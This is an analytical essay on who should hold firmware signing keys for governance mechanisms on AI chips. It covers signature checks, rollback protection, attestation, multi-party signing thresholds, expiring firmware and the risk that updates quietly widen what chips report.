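# Who Should Hold the Firmware Signing Keys for Governance Mechanisms on AI Chips

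## How a signed update can change what an AI chip reports

AI chips are specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of the chip, or of the server that houses it, that reports or restricts how the owner uses the chip. Researchers and legislators have proposed these mechanisms mainly to catch the smuggling of chips past export controls and to let companies or states show that they are following rules about AI development.

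Most of the proposals depend on firmware, the low-level software that controls a device's hardware and can usually be replaced by an update. Firmware determines a chip's reporting scope, meaning what it measures, in what detail, and to whom it reports. A chip accepts new firmware only if it has a valid digital signature, which is made with a secret number called the signing key. Whoever holds the key, or a share of it, is a custodian, which can be a person, a company, a state or a joint body. A custodian who can sign alone can change the reporting scope of every chip that accepts the key, including chips that customers bought years earlier.

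### What the mechanisms do

American export officials have no reliable way to track an AI chip after it is sold. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia and ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller. The smuggler installed the chips in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China.

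A location check is meant to expose that kind of diversion. A server at a known place sends the chip a short message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. That is precise enough to confirm, for instance, that a chip is not in China, and the check doesn't reveal what the chip computes. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that Google already tracks the location of the AI chips in its own data centres.

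Workload reports reveal more about the owner's business. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which chips attach signed "receipts" to the intermediate results of a computation. One set of receipts might record that devices A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z arithmetic operations to a trained model. The chips can then condense these into a single receipt certifying that the total stayed below some limit, and the owner only has to show a regulator that one.

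An operating licence restricts use directly. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a small signed file that names one chip, carries a serial number to prevent reuse, and grants a set number of clock cycles. The paper's sample licence grants 10^15 cycles, which last just under six days on a chip running at two billion cycles a second. When the cycles run out, the chip halts until its owner supplies another licence.

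Congress is close to requiring something of this kind. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The definition that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), covers software, firmware and hardware mechanisms as well as periodic on-site audits, so the department could choose a method that involves no new firmware. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a slate of chip bills to the year-end defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The chip industry's trade association had called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that representatives of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips,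 had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues wrote up for ARIA, a British government research funder. It seals the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, reads all the data and instructions passing in either direction, and signs claims about them with a private key. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the key and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing fuses. The guarantee processor can be used just to verify claims, or it can enforce a ruleset, for example by blocking any training run above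 a certain size. Its firmware can be updated, and the device could stop working unless the owner installs an update every three months or so. Nobody has yet built the full design. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates its core function, on-chip metering of computation, as still needing research and development.

### How an update reaches the chip

Engineers write an update as source code and compile it into a binary file, the bytes that the processor will run. A hash function then reduces the file to a short fingerprint, called a hash. The sample code in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) uses SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit hash whatever the size of the file. Changing one byte of the file produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash.

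The custodian uses the signing key to compute a signature from the hash. The file and signature can then travel to the data centre by any route, because the chip will detect a change to either.

When an update file arrives, the chip recomputes the file's hash and checks the signature using a public key. Designers store this key, or a hash of it, in read-only memory or in fuses that the factory burns once, to keep attackers from replacing it with their own. The code that makes this first check belongs to the root of trust, the small part of a chip that checks all later code and that the rest of the system has to rely on.

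Two conditions decide the outcome. Write F for the firmware file, v for its version number, s for the signature, P for the public key in the chip, and c for the lowest version that the chip still accepts. The chip runs F only if

Verify(P, hash(F), s) = true, and v ≥ c.

Each time the chip starts, secure boot makes each stage of code check the next stage's signature before running it. Nvidia's documentation for its H100 chip, which Petrie quotes, describes a component that authenticates the firmware before it lets the GPU start.

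The condition on v provides rollback protection. Without it, an owner could reinstall an old version that has a valid signature but lacks a newer restriction. An update can raise the counter c, which is stored in fuses or similar one-way memory so that nobody can lower it. Installing new firmware does not always raise the counter, so Petrie wants regulators to confirm that it has gone up.

In attestation, an AI chip compiles a statement of facts about itself, including its firmware version, and signs it with its own private key. The manufacturer keeps a list of the matching public keys, so a remote recipient can tell that the statement comes from a genuine chip.

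Neither condition concerns what F does. The sample function in Petrie and Aarne takes four inputs: the firmware file, the signatures, the list of authorised signers and the number of signatures required. It has no input for the file's effect on reporting, and a signature check could not easily use one, because it treats the file as a string of bytes to hash.

### A report that grows

A hypothetical company buys 10,000 chips with guarantee processors and firmware version 7. Under version 7, each chip times its pings to several landmark servers, works out whether it is inside a permitted region, and once a month produces a signed statement containing only the fact that it is in an allowed country. Petrie and colleagues describe this kind of claim. The chip can also ping a landmark without identifying itself, so the landmark's operator does not learn where the chip is.

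Then someone finds a serious flaw in version 7, and the custodian signs version 8 to repair it. Version 8 also adds two items to the monthly statement: the number of chips working together in the same cluster, and a fingerprint (a hash) of the program and model files the owner loaded for each workload.

Neither addition requires new hardware. A guarantee processor that sets up encrypted links within a cluster can count them, and one that issues receipts can already hash data. Even ordinary AI chips collect much of the data needed. Ansari notes that the H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power use and traffic between chips, and firmware interfaces give access to them.

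The new items are small but revealing. Cluster size shows which customers have enough connected chips to train a large model. The recipient cannot reconstruct the files from a workload fingerprint, but anyone with a copy of a published model can hash it and look for a match. The recipient can also see when two companies run identical files, or when one company switches to a new model. Each fingerprint is 32 bytes, so the fingerprints of a thousand workloads take up 32 kilobytes.

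Every protection in the design continues to work.

| Protection | What it establishes | Result under version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check | The custodian approved this exact file | Passes |
| Secure boot | The chip starts only with signed code | Passes at every start |
| Rollback protection | The version is not older than the counter allows | Passes, and once the counter moves, rules out version 7 |
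| Attestation | A genuine chip is running version 8 | Passes, and the statement is true |
| Encryption | Only the intended recipient can read the report | Works, with a recipient that the firmware specifies |
| Tamper-proof enclosure | Nobody has opened the device | Intact |

Attestation comes closest to revealing the change, because it reports a new firmware version. But the version number and hash would also have changed if the custodian had only repaired the flaw. A recipient or an owner can learn from attestation that the firmware is different, but needs another source to learn how it differs.

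In the hypothetical case, rollback protection works against the owner, because the old firmware is the version that protected the owner's privacy and the counter prevents the owner from reinstalling it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers FlexHEG as a basis for treaties, proposes rollback protection together with attestation to guard against a state that agrees to stricter firmware while secretly running the old version in some of its data centres. Both tools suit that purpose.

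Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a report in transit. But the guarantee processor handles the owner's data before the report is encrypted, and its firmware determines what the report contains and whose key encrypts it. Encryption may even make matters worse for the owner, who cannot read a report encrypted for someone else.

The enclosure is meant to stop physical attacks. One well-known attack disturbs a chip's supply voltage during the signature check so that the chip accepts unsigned firmware. A custodian doesn't need such an attack, because the update arrives through the channel the designers provided. Once version 8 is running, the enclosure also prevents the owner from physically accessing the chip to remove the new function.

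Owners can still resist in some ways, because they control the network connection and can decline to install version 8. Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary updates sufficient if the chips serve only to verify claims, since each attestation includes the firmware version that produced it. The owner could stay on version 7 as long as the recipient accepted that version's reports. The owner loses that choice if firmware expires after three months, or if the rules require the chip to stop whenever a report fails to arrive.

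Surveillance is a familiar objection to hardware-enabled mechanisms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, warns that careless designs could give governments a new means of surveillance. The usual cautionary example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device from the US National Security Agency with a back door for government officials. Clipper's back door was there from the start, but a firmware update can add comparable access long after a buyer has inspected a chip and found nothing wrong.

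The FlexHEG researchers recognised this problem. In David Dalrymple's original concept, the ruleset would restrict later rulesets so that no update could add a requirement to report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this is most likely infeasible, at least in early versions. Someone would have to define "phoning home" precisely enough for a machine to detect it, and write a permanent layer of firmware that enforced the definition without error.

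### Four powers over one chip

Debates about who "controls" a governed chip tend to conflate four powers that different parties could hold: signing its firmware, issuing its operating licences, holding its attestation key, and receiving its reports.

A licensing body decides whether a chip may run. In Petrie's design, the regulator signs licences with its own private key, and the firmware contains the matching public key, protected by the chip maker's signature. The regulator can stop a chip by withholding its next licence. It cannot make the chip measure anything new, but it can ask about location or purpose on the licence application. Petrie would keep chip makers out of licensing decisions because refusing a customer could bring them bad publicity, which gives them a conflict of interest.

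The attestation key gives its holder less power than the firmware signing key. It belongs inside the chip, and in a sound design no person ever sees it. A thief who extracted it could forge reports from that one chip and make a smuggled device appear to be in an approved data centre, but the key would not let them change any chip's firmware. The manufacturer keeps the list of public keys, so it has a say over which chips count as genuine, but this is also separate from the power to change how they behave.

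A recipient of a chip's reports may leak the information in them, use it for a purpose the owner never agreed to, or press for a law that demands more information. But the chip keeps producing the same report until someone signs different firmware.

Whoever can sign firmware can affect all of these. An update can transfer the licensing power by replacing the regulator's public key, or it can add a recipient. It can also put false measurements into a report that the chip then signs with its genuine attestation key, although a root of trust that measures the firmware before it runs can at least keep the reported version number correct. Petrie and Aarne point out that an update can also change the list of people entitled to sign the next one. A stolen signing key therefore does much more damage than a stolen attestation key.

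Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence could state a minimum firmware version, so that owners cannot ignore an update. In the hypothetical case, if the licensing body set the minimum at 8, the company would have to accept the wider report or leave its 10,000 chips idle. But the licensing body would still need the custodian to have signed version 8. If different bodies control licensing and signing, forcing a wider report on an unwilling owner therefore takes the cooperation of both.

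### Why designers want updates at all

A chip that accepted no updates would not have this problem, but none of the designs above works that way, mainly because firmware has flaws. Every signed version that satisfies the counter remains usable, so a single faulty release can give an owner a lasting way around the mechanism. Petrie proposes releasing a corrected version and then advancing the counter. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) calls for a security module that blocks the chip from operating without valid, up-to-date firmware, which would force users to install the fix.

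The rules a chip applies can also change. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and Ansari cites a proposal to raise that figure tenfold. A chip with the threshold fixed in silicon would keep applying the old number. CNAS's working paper proposes letting exporters adjust the limits on how many chips can communicate at high speed, so that one generation of hardware does not lock in one approach.

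AI methods also change in ways that a fixed rule would miss. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a mixture of experts, a system of several neural networks that each handle part of the input. If a developer trains the networks with little communication between them, the chips cannot easily detect that they are working on parts of one larger system. Each network may then fall below a size limit that the whole system would exceed, and someone has to revise the limit.

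Waiting for new hardware would take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading chip designs takes one to four years, and that older chips stay useful for frontier AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation appears, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Petrie roughly estimated that a licensing mechanism delivered through firmware would take three months to reach a proof of concept and six to reach a more robust version.

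Some designs would exempt a small part of the firmware from updates, as a guarantee to owners. A baseline ruleset, for instance, would set a minimum of permitted computing that no later update could take away. Petrie and Aarne call it a major downside that nobody could repair a security flaw in the permanent part without the cooperation of the chips' users, some of whom might prefer to keep the flaw.

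## Proposals for who must approve an update

A chip that accepts firmware updates needs someone to sign them. Published proposals for the signer range from the chip's manufacturer to a group of rival states. Nobody has yet run a signing scheme shared between states on AI chips, so the case for each candidate rests on reasoning about what it could do with the key and who would refuse to trust it.

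Joint approval was part of FlexHEG from the beginning. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo that set out the idea, envisaged rules set through a multilateral process and periodic firmware updates with several signatures. The memo did not name the signers, but later papers suggest some and examine what happens when signers disagree or cheat.

### Five candidates

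| Custodian | What it could do alone | Who would distrust it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Change the reporting scope of every chip it has sold | Foreign governments, customers with secrets to protect |
| One government | Widen reports from chips at home and abroad, or stop the chips | Other states, chip owners |
| Chip owner | Remove reports and restrictions from its own chips | Regulators, rival states |
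| Quorum of states | Nothing, unless enough members agree | States outside the quorum or in its minority, chip owners |
| International body | Everything a chip maker could do, across all makers' chips | Major powers that do not control it |

By default, the chip maker approves updates. Petrie and Aarne note that on consumer devices, the manufacturer signs new firmware and the device accepts nothing else. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on security hardware in cars, describes a system in which the car maker controls a root key that authorises intermediate keys, which sign the firmware. Anyone who obtained the private signing keys could send malicious updates with valid signatures to an entire fleet. A chip maker's keys could also be stolen, or its home government could order it to sign an update, and foreign buyers would have to consider both risks.

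Excluding the maker entirely would be hard, though, because AI chip designs are generally proprietary. Petrie and Aarne expect that anyone who wants to change the firmware will need substantial help from the designers. An outside approver could reject updates but might be unable to write them. If the maker declined to fix a flaw, a council of states that held all the keys would have no update to approve. The open-source guarantee processor that the FlexHEG researchers want would reduce this dependence on the maker.

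A single government with the key could make chips report more information or disable them without anyone else's approval. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that even the lesser power to license the operation of chips in its territory would give a government substantially more power over individual users, which it could abuse. Other states would also fear spying. The paper mentions speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately put subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG.

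In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report on the design, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) responded to the fear of government control by arguing that a determined government could already allow only licensed cloud providers to buy powerful chips and require those providers to monitor their customers. This is a fair reply for domestic chips but a weaker one for exported chips, because a government has much less control over a data centre abroad, while a signing key works equally well in either place.

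At the other end of Petrie and colleagues' range, the chip's owner alone signs updates. No one could then make the chip report more information without the owner's consent. This may be enough for voluntary claims, since attestation identifies the firmware behind each one, but it cannot enforce a restriction, because the owner could sign firmware that removes it.

Designers could instead make the chip's owner one of several required signers. The owner could then block an update that makes the chip report more information, but could just as easily block one that adds a legitimate new limit. The interim report gives owners a weaker role, in which they compile the firmware from published source code and review information before it leaves the device. This review might let an owner notice that the chip is reporting more, but the owner couldn't refuse the change if it came in a mandatory update.

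*International Security Applications* proposes that the states themselves hold the signing keys, rather than a neutral international body. The international body would standardise the design, oversee the factories, and keep a registry of chip plants, chips and data centres. Petrie and colleagues argue that it is extremely difficult to find or create an entity that all the major powers would trust to enforce rules, and they propose FlexHEG as a technical substitute for one. Giving an international body sole control of the signing key would require the same trust that FlexHEG is supposed to make unnecessary.

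The remaining option is a quorum, in which no member can act alone and the members need not be states. *Governable AI* (2025), a separate proposal for enforcing rules on AI systems, lets any M of N authorised individuals approve a set of rules, and likens this to a vote in parliament. Each signer uses a private key on a USB device to sign the hash of the rules. The choice of individuals matters because if M of them answer to the same ministry, that ministry can in effect approve rules alone.

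### Counting signatures on the chip

Under k-of-n approval, a chip accepts an update once at least k of n named parties have signed it. Petrie and Aarne give sample code for the check, which works as follows:

1. Compute the hash of the firmware file.
2. Take the first signature and look up the signer's name on the list of approvers. Skip the signature if the name is missing or has already counted.
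3. Check the signature against that approver's public key, and add the name to the count if it passes.
4. Repeat with the next signature. Accept the file as soon as the count reaches k, and reject it if the signatures run out first.

Suppose the list names five approvers, A to E, and k is 3. A file arrives with two signatures from A, one from B that belongs to a different file, one from an unlisted party and one from C. The chip counts A and C once each, rejects B's signature and ignores the unlisted party's. With only two valid signers, it refuses the file. If D also signs, the chip has three valid signers and accepts the update, even if E has never seen it.

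The check is only as good as the list. The code recognises duplicates by name, so a party that managed to register two names would count twice. The code also gives every approver one vote. If states negotiated different numbers of votes, the chip would have to add up weights instead of names. (A threshold signature, which the holders of key shares produce jointly, could replace the count altogether.)

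Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different kinds of update. A change to the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a parameter file within a specified range. For instance, four of five approvers might have to sign new firmware, while three could set a limit on training runs anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 operations. A chip can apply this rule automatically because it can check whether a number lies within a range. Whether the rule protects owners depends on what the designers class as a parameter. If the file lists how often a chip reports and to whom, the smaller majority can make it report more often or to more recipients without changing the firmware.

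A lower approval threshold for urgent security fixes would also be risky, because the same approvers who could pass a pure repair could pass one that includes other changes, such as version 8 in the hypothetical case.

An update can also change the value of k or the list of approvers, so three approvers under a 3-of-5 rule could sign firmware that names only themselves and shut the other two out of later decisions. Requiring all five signatures to change the list would prevent this, but if one approver permanently lost its key, the others could not replace that approver. In their interim report, Petrie and colleagues listed stolen keys, deleted keys and changes to the voters as questions for further research. They also wanted a way to recover from a faulty update without weakening security.

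Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, discusses the theft and deletion of a different kind of key, one that signs operating licences. In that design, thousands of small circuits in each chip stop working unless they receive fresh licences. The public keys used to check the licences are part of the silicon, so no update can change who issues them. A thief with the private keys could license any number of chips, and someone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable all the chips. Petrie suggests guarding against theft by requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the keys, and by giving different batches of chips different keys. He suggests keeping encrypted backups in several places in case keys are deleted. The same measures would apply to firmware keys, though in both cases each backup gives a thief another place to look for the keys.

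### Unanimity or a supermajority

An appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* sets out a basic configuration for rules that several states control. Every approver must sign every change. Each update expires after a set period, for example three months. If the approvers cannot all agree on the next update, a smaller group of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one. The approvers would probably be major states or blocs, and the factory would install their public keys when it assembled the device. Smaller states might act together as one approver.

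Requiring unanimous approval makes rules hard to change, which is its purpose. No government could use the chips to pursue its own political aims, because any other approver could refuse to sign. But the approver least worried about a risk also decides whether a rule against it passes. Adding approvers makes it more likely that one of them will barely worry about a given risk, and it slows every decision in a field that moves quickly.

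The same veto would protect states from one another, but it would limit surveillance of chip owners only if at least one state objected. Governments that disagree about almost everything else may still all want to know which companies run large clusters. In their interim report, Petrie and colleagues therefore also wanted legal, perhaps constitutional, limits on the rules governments could put into the chips.

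The main alternative in the appendix is a vote by majority or supermajority. States could have different numbers of votes, and a large multinational company might have enough leverage to negotiate for some. That would give at least a few chip owners a voice. But a coalition could outvote a major state and, for example, slow down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by that state, perhaps to force it to share its technology. According to the appendix, major states would probably insist on enough votes to block any change, which would in effect make their approval mandatory.

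They give the wrong number for this, however. According to the appendix, a state needs at least n − k votes to block new rules on its own. It actually needs one more. If a state withholds b votes, the others have n − b, and they fail to reach k only if

n − b < k, which means b ≥ n − k + 1.

When 67 of 100 votes are required, a state needs 34 votes for a veto, because holding only 33 leaves the others with the 67 they need. The appendix's formula, n − k, gives 33, so a state that negotiated for that number would end up one vote short. The error is clearest under unanimity, where k equals n and the formula implies that a state with no votes could block everything.

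There is still a case for letting a supermajority overrule a single state, because it could prevent that state from using its veto to protect a dangerous concentration of power. The paper suggests that states might accept this if they were sufficiently unsure which of them would end up in the minority. That seems unlikely for the United States and China, which can already guess which states those would be.

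### Firmware that expires

The appendix proposes limited firmware lifetimes to make owners install new rules. An onboard clock measures the lifetime, and a device whose firmware has expired locks down or falls back to a baseline ruleset. Each update specifies its own lifetime, so approvers can change the length over time. The appendix suggests perhaps one month for the first versions, when bugs are most likely, and longer periods once the firmware is stable. The periods would become shorter again if AI began to advance so fast that the rules needed frequent revision.

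States could instead promise to update, prove through attestation that they had done so, and retaliate against any state that had not. Even with rollback protection to stop states from quietly reverting to the old firmware, a state could delay its own update until the others had installed theirs. For a while, it would be the only one able to break the new rule.

The interim report suggests a gentler incentive, in which up-to-date chips could refuse to work with outdated ones, for example by declining to send them advanced AI models. Petrie and colleagues were unsure whether this would be enough to keep the system effective. An owner with a large cluster of identical chips could leave them all on the old version and lose little, at least until the owner wanted something from chips outside the cluster, such as an AI model.

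With expiry, an approver's refusal to sign stops the chips when the time limit is reached, rather than leaving the existing rules in place. The approver can therefore demand concessions in return for a signature, which the appendix calls holding the system hostage.

In the worst case, a state has secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips. It could refuse to sign further updates and let everyone else's chips lock down while its own kept running. Even without a lockdown, it could block an update that fixes the flaw and remain the only state free of the rules. The main text of *International Security Applications* suggests that this possibility alone might make enforced rulesets unacceptable to key states.

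Partly for that reason, the paper favours agreements in which chips only verify claims. If one side detects cheating, it can abandon the limits at once because nothing on its chips enforces them, so the cheating side gains a smaller lead. The paper adds that owners would always know what they were verifying and could refuse. That depends on the firmware, however, so it still matters who can sign the next version.

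### Extensions and double-signing

The appendix would weaken the hostage-taker's position by requiring fewer approvers to extend the current firmware's lifetime than to approve a new version. In the simplest variant, one signature is enough for an extension. A low threshold poses little danger to privacy, because an extension cannot add anything to a chip's reports, but it does pose a danger to enforcement.

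Suppose all five approvers sign version 9, which tightens a limit, while version 8 is due to expire on 31 March. One of them also secretly signs an extension for version 8. That approver installs version 9 in the data centres that others can inspect and keeps running version 8 elsewhere. The chips running version 8 work normally because they have a valid extension and cannot detect that version 9 exists.

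The appendix proposes three remedies, which designers could combine. The simplest is to require more signatures for an extension, so that one party cheating alone cannot produce one. But this partly restores the power to take hostages. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two can refuse an extension and make demands of the third. According to the appendix, some people might welcome this as leverage for a fairer distribution of AI's benefits, or for more safety.

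Attestation, combined with rollback protection, offers a second check. But a state could move some chips to a secret data centre and claim that they cannot report because they were lost in transit.

The third remedy would put each approver's private key inside a separate guarantee processor. This device would stamp every signature with a serial number or time, keep a record of what it had signed, and refuse to sign two versions that could be valid at once. The proposal leaves the details to further research. One difficulty, according to Petrie and Aarne, is that proving an approver did not sign something would probably require evidence from every device that contains its key, whereas anyone can prove that it did sign by showing the signature. The backups that protect against deletion would make this harder, because each one is another device that could have signed.

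A high threshold makes it possible to trace approvers who sign two different versions of an update. If each version needs signatures from k of n approvers, the two versions need 2k signatures in total, so at least 2k − n approvers must have signed both. That is at least one approver under a 3-of-5 rule and at least three under a 4-of-5 rule. Anyone who obtained both files could identify them from the signatures. This works only after the second file is discovered, and an approver could still claim that their key was stolen.

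### Accepting the veto

Designers could instead accept that any approver may stop the chips. The appendix argues that if AI development could affect everyone's survival, it should perhaps continue only while all the major parties consent. The paper's main text describes a similar arrangement in which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing. The blocs would not expect to use this power often, but it would give states that had fallen behind a way to make the leaders slow down or share their technology.

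Hospitals and power grids may also come to depend on AI, and a dispute over research should not shut them down. The authors therefore think a veto would be most workable if AI research and finished systems ran on separate chips. The veto would apply to the research chips, while the others would have a baseline ruleset that kept them running but made them unsuitable for research.

The argument depends on every approver suffering from a shutdown. A state that had already defeated the mechanism on its own chips would not suffer, and it could use a veto to halt its rivals' research while continuing its own. Vetoes therefore require more confidence in the hardware than the other arrangements do, and early hardware is unlikely to justify that confidence.

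Writers in 2026 disagree about whether hardware or politics is the main obstacle. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that adoption limits hardware governance more than technical feasibility does. It suggests that chip makers would prefer one multilateral standard to a separate product line for each set of rules. Ansari found that the mechanisms most necessary for verifying a treaty are also the least mature. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and four more years to deploy them widely enough. In that time, the concentration of chip manufacturing that makes such rules possible to impose may decline. For the approval step alone, the view that adoption is the main obstacle is more convincing, since counting signatures takes only a page of code and standard cryptography. Ansari's objection applies to the hardware that has to run that code under attack.

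### The odds with independent custodians

A small calculation shows how the choice of k trades the risk of an unauthorized update against the risk that a needed update is blocked. Suppose each custodian has a 5% chance in any year that someone steals its key or forces it to sign, and a 10% chance of being unavailable when an update is needed. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that these events are independent across custodians.

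An attacker needs k compromised custodians. An update fails if n − k + 1 custodians are unavailable, the same number that it takes to block a vote. With p for the chance of compromise and q for the chance of being unavailable, the probabilities are

P(malicious update possible) = the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

P(needed update fails) = the sum, for j from n − k + 1 to n, of C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j)

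where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i custodians out of n. For 3-of-5, the first sum is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵, or about 0.0012.

| Rule | Malicious update possible within a year | Needed update fails |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 5% | 10% |
| 1-of-5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

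Compared with a single custodian, a 3-of-5 rule cuts the chance of a malicious update by a factor of about 43 and the chance of a failed update by a factor of about 12. Requiring unanimity almost eliminates malicious updates, but the approvers could not issue a needed security fix two times in five.

Expiring firmware makes this worse. If all five approvers had to sign a renewal every three months, and their absences at each deadline were independent, there would be an 88% chance of missing at least one of the year's four deadlines. This supports the appendix's use of two thresholds, unanimity for new rules and a 3-of-5 vote for extensions. An absent approver would still delay rule changes, but the chance of a lockdown at any one deadline would be only 0.86%. The table is also evidence against letting a single approver grant extensions, because there is a 23% chance each year that at least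 one of the five is in the wrong hands.

The first column covers a single year, but chips last longer than that. If thefts go unnoticed and nobody replaces the keys, an attacker can collect them one at a time, and the chance that at least three of the five are compromised rises to 8% over five years. If the custodians replaced all their keys every year, the five-year chance would be about 0.6%. Replacing keys means changing the list of public keys on every chip, so this protection isn't possible if the list is permanent.

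### When custodians fail together

Real custodians would share suppliers, allies and laws. Most would probably store their keys in a tamper-resistant device called a hardware security module, as Petrie recommends. Suppose all five bought the same model, and each year there was a 1% chance that someone discovered a flaw exposing the keys in every unit. The chance of a malicious update would rise from 0.12% to 1.1% under the 3-of-5 rule, and would be 1.0% under 5-of-5. When a shared flaw accounts for most of the risk, giving each custodian different equipment would help more than requiring more signatures.

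A weakness in the signature algorithm would affect every custodian who used it, which is why Petrie and Aarne want signatures that resist quantum computers. The guarantee processor checks all the signatures, and Ansari describes it as a single point of failure. An attacker who defeats its checking code doesn't need any custodian's key.

An alliance among custodians can remove the benefit of requiring several signatures. If three of the five custodians are governments that always act together, they can pass an update by themselves, and no update can pass without them. If the alliance has the same 5% and 10% figures as any other custodian, the 3-of-5 rule produces exactly 5% and 10%, as if there were only one custodian.

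One country could also control updates if the custodians were companies and non-profit organisations that all operated under its laws. A court could order three of them to sign, or a sanctions law could forbid them to sign updates for chips in a rival country. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three custodians could pass or block an update, so limiting each country to two would prevent it from doing either alone. Under a 4-of-5 rule, two custodians could block an update, so the limit would have to be one per country. Allied countries may need to count as one.

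Custodians can also make the same honest mistake. If all five rely on the chip maker's description of an update, or on a single laboratory's review, one false statement can produce five valid signatures. The 5% figure does not cover this case because it involves no theft. To be independent in this respect, custodians would have to examine the update separately.

Some designs would extend the division of control to the hardware. *International Security Applications* suggests that two rival blocs could each design and manufacture a guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed, so a back door in one would be useless without a matching one in the other. The paper acknowledges that this might raise the cost of the security measures from, say, 5% of the chip's cost to 10%. As under a unanimity rule, either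 bloc could stop the chips, in this case by making its processor disagree. The interim report considers three processors from different manufacturers that decide by a two-thirds vote, so that one faulty processor could not stop the other two. The blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors, so *International Security Applications* suggests building several enclosures, one inside another, each from a different bloc.

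## Proposals for limiting what a valid signature can do

Choosing the approvers carefully makes a bad update less likely, but it does not protect against an update that the approvers want. Several designs therefore try to restrict what an update can do even when every required signature is valid. They all face the same difficulty, because the next update can delete any restriction that is part of the firmware. Suppose version 7 in the hypothetical case contained a line of code that limited the monthly statement to the chip's country. Version 8 could omit that line, and the chip would still accept the update.

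A lasting restriction has to be built into the hardware or into code that updates cannot change. This stops the custodian from removing the restriction, but it also means that nobody can repair it. Permanent start-up code in phones and game consoles has had serious flaws that last as long as the device.

### Limits built into the circuit

Petrie's embedded off-switch sets a limit that no firmware update can change. Each of its thousands of small circuits starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. The circuit generates a random number, waits for a licence issued for that number, and then subtracts one from its allowance for every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops doing its share of the chip's ordinary work, such as routing data. Firmware may carry the licences around the chip, but the circuit's security doesn't depend on anything outside the circuit.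 Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of a chip like the H100.

Since nobody could patch the circuits, Petrie would put several different designs on each chip, so that one flaw would not defeat them all. In one variant, which uses no cryptography, the factory burns 10,000 secret bits into the circuit and gives the licensing body a copy. Each licence has to reveal 50 bits that the circuit picks at random. After about 100 licences over five years, an eavesdropper would know up to half the bits and would need about 2^25 guesses to fake a licence. If the circuit took a second to check each guess, this would take about a year.

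Variety can replace patching here because the restriction is simple. A circuit can count operations and check a licence, but it cannot detect when a monthly report has become too detailed. The off-switch would therefore stop a firmware custodian from cancelling the licensing system, but not from expanding the reports. Even simple enforcement hardware is at an early stage. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that such mechanisms remain largely policy proposals rather than designs engineers could build.

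### Updates that owners may decline

The easiest way to protect owners is to publish signed updates and let owners decide whether to install them. This is enough when chips only verify claims, as the hypothetical case showed.

The drawback is that owners could also decline repairs. If version 7 had a flaw that let owners understate how much computing they did, those who benefited would have no reason to install the fix. A recipient could press them to update by refusing reports from version 7, but it could use the same pressure to make owners accept reports that disclose more.

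Governments have other ways to press owners to update. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) suggests compelling updates by law where possible. Otherwise, owners might have to update to keep their warranty or a favourable status for future chip purchases. Updates are therefore "voluntary" only in that the chip itself does not force them. Petrie and colleagues accept this, and expect that a government might compel some owners to share information but that the device itself would almost never do so. They think verification without forced updates is probably the best way to preserve the spirit of Dalrymple's original concept.

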